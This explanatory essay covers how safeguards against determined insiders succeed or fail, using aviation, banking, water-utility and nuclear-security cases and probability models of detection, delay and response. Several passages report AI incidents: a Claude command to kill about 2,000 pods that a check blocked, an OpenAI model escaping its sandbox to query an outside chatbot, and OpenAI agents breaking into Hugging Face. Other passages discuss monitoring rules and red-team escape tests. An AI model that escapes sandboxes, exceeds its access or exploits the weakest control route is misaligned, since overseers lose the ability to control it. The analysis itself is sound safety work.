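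The reinforced cockpit door has also protected passengers from a pilot. In March 2012, the captain of a JetBlue flight from New York to Las Vegas began to speak incoherently and told the first officer that they were not going to Las Vegas. When the captain left the cockpit, the first officer called in an off-duty captain to help. The locked door then kept the first captain out, passengers restrained him, and the aircraft landed safely in Texas. This is the only case in BEA's list of earlier events that resembles a stopped attempt, though it is unclear what the captain would have done.

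In October 2023, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat on a Horizon Air flight tried to shut down both engines. According to US prosecutors, the two pilots on duty stopped him after a brief struggle, and he left the cockpit. He later said he had believed he was dreaming. The flight shows the value of having colleagues present, but the extra person in the cockpit was also the source of the danger, which is a drawback BEA raised about the two-person rule.

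In October 2008, the US mortgage company Fannie Mae dismissed a contract engineer, who left behind a program meant to wipe its servers on 31 January 2009. The delay gave his colleagues time to find it, and another engineer did so five days after the dismissal. If he had set it for the evening of his dismissal, it would probably have run. A court later sentenced him to 41 months in prison. A mandatory wait before any new program reaches thousands of servers would make finding such programs less dependent on luck.

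Banks have used dual control for far longer than computer operators have. One employee enters a large payment and another releases it. This doesn't protect against a thief who has both employees' credentials, but a payment between countries usually passes through other banks, which make their own checks. In February 2016, thieves who had broken into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank ordered 35 transfers, worth $951 million, from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York bank blocked 30 of them and let five through. A bank further along the route queried a misspelled name on one of the five, worth $20 million, and Bangladesh recovered that money. The thieves got away with $81 million, about 9% of what they had tried to take.

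Much of that success was luck. According to later press reports, the New York bank looked closely at the transfers because a word in an address happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Still, the thieves did not control the people who made the checks, and those people could hold a payment without suspecting theft.

If the charges are accurate, a 2025 case comes close to a controlled comparison of closed and open accounts. One afternoon that February, a company that hosts data for US government agencies dismissed twin brothers at the same time. The Justice Department, which charged them in December, alleges that both tried to get back into the company's systems within minutes. The company had already closed one brother's account, and his attempt failed. It had missed the other's, and he allegedly deleted about 96 databases.

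### Why stopped attempts rarely become public

Victims, police and journalists want an explanation when an attempt succeeds, but when a lock stops one, there is often nothing to explain to outsiders. The employer may dismiss the person quietly to avoid embarrassment, a lawsuit or questions about how close the attempt came. Describing a control that worked can also help the next person get around it. Many people who meet a lock give up, leaving one refused command that looks like a typing error.

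Data on deliberate acts is scarce even in aviation, which investigates its failures more thoroughly than most industries. BEA searched its own database and that of the International Civil Aviation Organization and found 12 events since 1980 in which a crew member's deliberate act or mental disorder endangered a flight. It attributes the lack of data to people's reluctance to report such events, missing investigations, continuing court cases and medical confidentiality.

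Public cases can greatly overstate how often a lock fails if successful bypasses are reported more often than stopped attempts. Suppose determined operators make 100 attempts against a lock, and it stops 80. All 20 successes become public, but only four of the stopped attempts (5%) do. A reader of the 24 public cases would conclude that the lock fails 83% of the time, when it actually fails 20% of the time.

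In general, if a lock stops a share s of attempts, and the public learns of a share a of the successes and a share b of the stopped attempts, then the share of known attempts that the lock stopped is

sb / (sb + a(1 − s)).

The known cases can show how a control fails, but not how often, because nobody can work out s from them without knowing b. Four well-documented failures and a handful of stopped attempts could occur whether locks nearly always work or seldom do.

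The bias can also make safeguards look more effective than they are. Some successful attempts never become public because nobody notices them, as could easily have happened if the change to Grok had been subtler. An organization that publishes its stopped attempts may also count clumsy ones that any lock would have caught.

AI companies are a partial exception to the silence. Anthropic and OpenAI have described many cases in 2026 in which a check blocked a command from their own AI systems, including Claude's attempt to end processes on about 2,000 pods. Their software records each blocked command automatically, no employee's reputation is at stake, and the companies benefit from showing that the checks work. Employers have none of these reasons to publish what they know about a member of staff. As a result, the public evidence on stopping AI assistants is now much better than the evidence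 on stopping the people who use them.

### Five weaknesses

In the four main cases, nobody is known to have had a willing accomplice. The clearest example of a colleague's compliance comes from banking. In 2018, India's Punjab National Bank reported a fraud of nearly $2 billion. It accused two employees of one Mumbai branch of sending payment guarantees to other banks without recording them in its main accounting system. The bank traced such guarantees back to 2011. They came to light after one of the two employees retired and his successor asked a customer for the usual collateral. US bank regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive posts take two consecutive weeks off each year, partly because a stand-in is likely to find irregularities that a friendly colleague would overlook.

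With that case added, the failures support five general weaknesses:

| Weakness | Where it appeared | What would help at the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| The person has valid authority | Twitter, Germanwings | A cap on the dose for every account |
| The person can change or switch off the rule | Possibly Grok | Outside approval for any change to the cap |
| Another route avoids the control | Maroochy, possibly Grok | A limit in the dosing controller itself |
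| A colleague goes along with it | Punjab National Bank | An approver whom the operator can't choose |
| The harm comes before anyone can respond | Germanwings | A slow, reversible change of dose |

Valid authority is the hardest of these to remove, because somebody has to be able to run the plant. A US president ordering a nuclear launch is the extreme case. Power over the rule is easier to overlook. At Chernobyl, the plant's own regulations had let staff switch off some of the protections.

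Extra time to respond helps only if an organization can act on it. The Germanwings descent left people minutes to respond. Maroochy's engineers had ten days between confirming the intrusion and the large spill, but they lacked a dependable way to shut the intruder out.

A determined operator needs to find only one weakness. If the utility had an independent 90% chance of closing each of the five weaknesses, it would have about a 59% chance (0.9^5) of closing them all. The operator still has to find one that remains, which a former site supervisor will do much sooner than a trainee.

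### Deterrence, records and excuses

Warnings, logs and confirmation prompts still have some value against a determined operator. Defenders of these soft controls argue that they deter some attempts, record the rest and prevent anyone from claiming ignorance. The cases best support the claim that they record the attempts they don't deter.

Deterrence is hard to judge from people who went ahead, because anyone a log had deterred would not be among them. The Norwegian surveys of health workers suggest that logs change behaviour, sometimes even when the person has a good reason to look at a record. But the cases show that some people are hard to deter. Someone on their last day at work has little to fear from dismissal, and no later punishment could influence a pilot who intended to die. Boden was angry with both organizations he harmed and presumably expected not to be caught. A visible, reliable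 log might have deterred someone like him, but Maroochy didn't have one when he began.

In these cases, records were useful once they existed. Hunter Watertech's engineers could only reinstall software until they had a log, which helped them establish that a person was responsible. Prosecutors could then match the times of the attacks to the times when Boden's laptop was running. Better records would probably have shortened the Maroochy attack, which Abrams and Weiss say took place on at least 46 separate occasions. At Twitter, the company investigated and corrected its first explanation within two hours. The flight recorder on the Germanwings aircraft had also stored a warning sign, unusual altitude settings from the previous flight that morning, but nobody had a reason to read them between flights.

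Boden argued in court that system faults or errors by council staff could have produced some of the messages. This defence is weaker when the log records who gave each command.

The Twitter case is the best argument for using a specific prompt to counter ignorance. If the software had made the contractor type the account's name and confirm that millions of people would see the effect at once, he might have stopped. If he had gone on, he could hardly have said afterwards that he never expected the account to go down. Ignorance played no part in the Germanwings case, and Boden knew the pumping stations better than most of the council's own technicians.

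## Measuring whether a control prevents harm or delays it

The water utility can't learn from public cases how often its own controls would stop a determined operator, so it has to measure that itself. Engineers who protect nuclear plants from saboteurs have worked on a similar problem since at least the 1970s. They assume that an intruder with enough time will get through any fence or door. A barrier therefore prevents harm only if someone notices the attempt and the guards then arrive before the intruder finishes.

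### Detection, delay and response

*Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007), from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, divides protection into detection, delay and response. In this scheme, an alarm doesn't count as detection until a person has judged it real. Delay is the time the intruder then needs to get past the remaining barriers. Response time covers passing on the alarm, collecting equipment and reaching the intruder with enough people.

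This calculation excludes any delay before detection, because nobody has started to respond yet. If the utility holds any extreme dose for 60 minutes but alerts no one, a saboteur can wait an hour and the dose will rise as it would have without the hold. A form that takes ten minutes to fill in has the same weakness if nobody reads it until the next day.

A delay that nobody notices can still help. An operator who left out a decimal point may spot the error during the hour, and Whitehead and colleagues accept that delay can deter some intruders. They leave deterrence out of the calculation because it is extremely hard to measure. They also warn against assuming that a plant has deterred attackers just because nobody has attacked it.

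The manual measures protection by counting only detection that leaves enough time to respond. The critical detection point is the last moment when detection still leaves enough time. The manual rejects two simpler measures because the total delay doesn't show whether anyone notices the intruder, and the total chance of detection doesn't show whether they notice early enough.

Suppose water from the north plant reaches the first homes 50 minutes after a change of dose, and a response takes 30 minutes. Someone then has to notice an overdose within 20 minutes. The utility has three chances to do so:

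| What might reveal the overdose | Minutes after the change | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor alarm | 5 | 70% |
| A colleague checking the screen | 15 | 50% |
| A laboratory test | 25 | 99% |

If the three are independent, the chance that at least one reveals the overdose is 99.85%. But the chance of noticing it within 20 minutes is only 85%, because the laboratory test comes too late for the first homes. The test still helps people further away. If the utility wants to protect the first homes too, running the test five minutes earlier would help more than making it more accurate.

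Whitehead and colleagues assume that an intruder will try to avoid detection before the critical point and hurry after it. They also note that an insider may start at any point on the path to the target. An operator at a console is already past the fence, the door and the log-in screen, so the delay those barriers would cause an outsider adds no protection. A colleague in the room can help, but under the manual, a second person counts as a means of detecting an insider only if that person has a reliable way to raise the alarm.

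### Calculating the chance of interruption

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this reasoning into a calculation that engineers could run on a programmable pocket calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia's textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* includes the method in an appendix, *EASI Model*. With a single point of detection, the estimate is:

chance of interruption = chance of detection × chance that the alert reaches someone × chance that the response comes in time.

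Suppose a command can wreck the utility's largest pump in 4 minutes, and the engineer who can stop it needs 30 minutes to respond. The chance of interruption is zero even if the engineer learns of the command immediately, so a better alarm would not save the pump.

Now suppose a lock holds the same command for 60 minutes and alerts a colleague when the hold begins. The colleague recognizes a dangerous request 90% of the time, the alert gets through 95% of the time, and 90% of responses take less than an hour. The chance that the colleague stops the command rises from zero to 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 77%. Nearly one dangerous command in four would still run.

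The result depends heavily on the weakest term:

| Version of the 60-minute hold | Detection | Alert gets through | Response in time | Chance of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| Hold cut to 30 minutes | 90% | 95% | 50% | 43% |
| Hold extended to 24 hours | 90% | 95% | 100% | 86% |
| Colleague who rarely reads alerts | 14% | 95% | 90% | 12% |
| Same colleague, everything else perfect | 14% | 100% | 100% | 14% |

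The 14% is roughly the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's paid testers refused. With a colleague who rarely reads alerts, the utility could extend the hold to a week and still interrupt at most 14% of dangerous commands. Alerting a second person would help more. If two careful colleagues judge the alert independently, the chance of interruption rises from 77% to about 88%. With two colleagues who rarely read alerts, it is only about 22%.

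Interrupting an action in time may also fail to stop the harm. The nuclear manual separately estimates whether guards who reach an intruder can defeat that intruder. At the utility, a colleague who responds in time may lack the right to cancel the command or may believe the operator's explanation. If either happens in one out of ten timely responses, the original 77% drops to 69%.

Each figure applies to one route only. If a saboteur can also connect directly to the dosing controller, where the chance of interruption is 20%, the utility has a 20% chance of interrupting anyone who knows both routes. Improving the hold at the console would not raise that chance. Whitehead and colleagues likewise judge a plant by the path with the lowest chance of interruption.

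The calculation matters less for a pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, because nobody has to respond unless someone starts to replace the pump.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI set time limits for parts of this chain. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity by an AI model, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm.

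The rule makes stopping the default, which is sensible because people who are unsure often wait for more information. But the decision can take far longer than the stop. If an alert comes after 30 minutes, the decision takes another 30, and the stop through Control Room takes 35 seconds, the maximum Raj reports, the total is just over an hour. Cutting the decision to ten minutes would shorten that by a third, while an instant stop would shorten it by about 1%. An AI agent sending ten commands a second could send more than 36,000 in the full hour.

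OpenAI could pause a flagged job first and investigate afterwards, so that the pause wouldn't have to wait for a decision. For a research job, the main drawback would be lost work, but that could be substantial if most flags are false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring already adds about 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers.

In the September episode, when a model in training reached an outside chatbot, staff saw the alert quickly but let the run continue for about two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have.

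The known harm was small. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* reports at least 20 queries to the chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". Each query takes seconds, so a response that took minutes could not have prevented the first one. A faster response would have mattered if the model had gone on to attack another company.

In July, OpenAI did not discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week afterwards, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). With detection that late, even an instant stop could not have prevented the break-in.

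OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet when it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Closing a route is safer than relying on staff to react, provided the route really is closed, which it wasn't in September.

### Testing controls in service

The utility's figures of 0.9 and 0.95 are guesses until it tests them. One way to do this would be for software to show an approver a fake request for a dangerous dose every few days, mixed in with real requests. The server would discard the fake request whatever the approver answered, so a wrong approval would change nothing in the plant. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, with software that adds the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a real bag.

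Staff should know that the utility runs such tests but not which requests are tests. The test requests should vary. Some could contain an obvious typing error, and others a plausible story about contamination that the approver can disprove by reading a second sensor. Test requests may keep approvers alert, because they make dangerous requests less rare. If so, the results describe approvers who expect tests, and the utility can't assume they would stay as careful if the tests ended.

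An exercise can test routes nobody has thought of. The utility could give a trusted engineer an ordinary operator's account and ask the engineer to change a dummy set point, which has the same protection as the real dose but controls nothing. The engineer needs written permission and clear limits, and a few managers need to know about the exercise so they can end it. Shift staff should not know, because the exercise also measures whether they notice and what they do next.

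In a similar test, OpenAI has teams of its strongest AI models continuously try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or communicate with agents they should have no contact with, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Software can repeat such attempts far more often than a human team can. However, these tests look for ways an AI model could escape, and an employee with valid access to the controls may not need to escape.

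The utility should also check that revoked rights no longer work, because a completed form shows only that someone asked for the account to be closed. After someone leaves or changes jobs, an administrator can try the old account at the console, through the remote connection and through the AI assistant. The administrator should also check screens that were open when the right ended. These checks take little enough effort to do for every departure instead of a sample.

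Stops also need testing. OpenAI's staff expected the September run to end automatically, but it didn't. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days before that incident, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order telling state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable AI models and to check regularly that it works. At the utility, staff could place a harmless command on hold each month and time how long a colleague takes to cancel it. They should run some of these tests at three in the morning, when the response is likely to be slowest.

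Reviews of emergency overrides provide evidence from real use. The reviewer can ask whether the shift leader had a good reason, and also record when the chemist and the duty manager opened the alert and whether either of them checked that reason. If both opened it three hours later, nobody would have stopped a false emergency before the water reached most homes, so the safeguard failed even if the override was justified.

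### What a clean result proves

Suppose the utility plants 30 test requests and its approvers refuse all of them. The approvers could still be letting some dangerous requests through. If they let through 10%, the chance of 30 refusals in a row would be 0.9^30, or about 4%, and if they let through 5%, it would be 21%.

A common convention is to rule out only those failure rates that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible, f, after n clean tests is the solution to (1 − f)^n = 0.05, which is roughly 3 divided by n:

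| Tests without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Even if approvers pass all 30 tests, their failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. In the earlier example with 40 staff, that would mean a yearly risk of disaster of up to 2%, compared with 18% without any check. At one test a week, 30 tests take about seven months and 300 take almost six years, by which time many of the approvers will have changed jobs.

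A small test is much better at showing that a control is bad than that it is good. For example, 70 attempts were enough to show a problem with US airport screening. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover government investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of the 70.

Years without a disaster are even weaker evidence than clean tests. If all 40 staff could set an extreme dose without an approver, the utility would still have about a 13% chance of going ten years without a disaster. Its managers might then credit a control that had never received a dangerous request.

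### Signs of decay

A test describes the control on the day of the test. Between tests, the utility can watch for signs that people have stopped using the control as intended:

| Measure | Sign of decay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Approvers accept almost everything | Nearly all requests may be harmless |
| Time spent per approval | Most decisions take a second or two | An approver may leave a request open without reading it |
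| Standing exceptions | Their number and age increase | Bypasses that nobody recorded |
| Unused rights | Many rights go unused for a year | Dangerous rights that people use every day |
| Shared accounts | One account is active at two desks | Colleagues who take turns at one open screen |

The approval rate is the easiest of these measures to misread because dangerous commands are so rare at the utility. Over 250 requests, a perfect approver and one who approves everything without reading it would usually have identical records. If the utility added ten test requests for dangerous commands, the perfect approver would refuse all ten and the careless one would refuse none.

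Approval time is more informative when the utility compares it with the length of the request. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word request takes 15 seconds to read. An approver who decides in two seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, unless the request is so familiar that a glance is enough. But once staff learn that managers track the time, some will wait 15 seconds and then click. Their times will improve without their approvals getting better, so managers should use the measure to decide where to plant more tests, not to rank staff.

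The number of standing exceptions, tracked over time, shows most clearly whether a control is decaying. Anthropic's count of users who let whole classes of commands run without approval is one such measure, and its steady rise revealed more than any single month's figure. The utility could record how many exceptions exist when it introduces a control and ask for a new reason every three months for each one it keeps. If the official count falls, an inspector should check that staff haven't replaced the exceptions with unofficial workarounds.

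Interpreting unused rights takes some judgement, because an emergency right should go unused most years. Even a few shared accounts are serious, because they can make the other measures wrong. If two operators know each other's passwords, one can both request and approve a dose, and the log will show two people.

### Why tests of error say little about intent

Most planted requests imitate a slip or a mistake that reaches a random approver at a random time. A determined operator chooses the time and, if the software allows it, the approver. Suppose 36 of the utility's 40 staff refuse every dangerous request and the other four approve everything. If tests assigned approvers at random, about 10% of the dangerous requests would be approved. An operator who knew who the four were and could choose one of them would succeed every time.

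An operator who intends harm can tailor a request to get past the control. A request for 15 milligrams per litre instead of 1.5 tests whether approvers notice a missing decimal point, but a saboteur could ask for a less obvious dose and give a convincing reason. An exercise in which a trusted engineer plays the saboteur is more realistic, but the engineer has only a few weeks and no grievance, while a real insider may have spent years learning which colleagues never ask questions.

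After a refusal, an operator who made a slip corrects it, but a determined operator can keep trying until someone investigates and suspends their rights. The utility therefore needs to test what happens after a refusal, for example by having the trusted engineer send the same refused request three times and recording when somebody calls.
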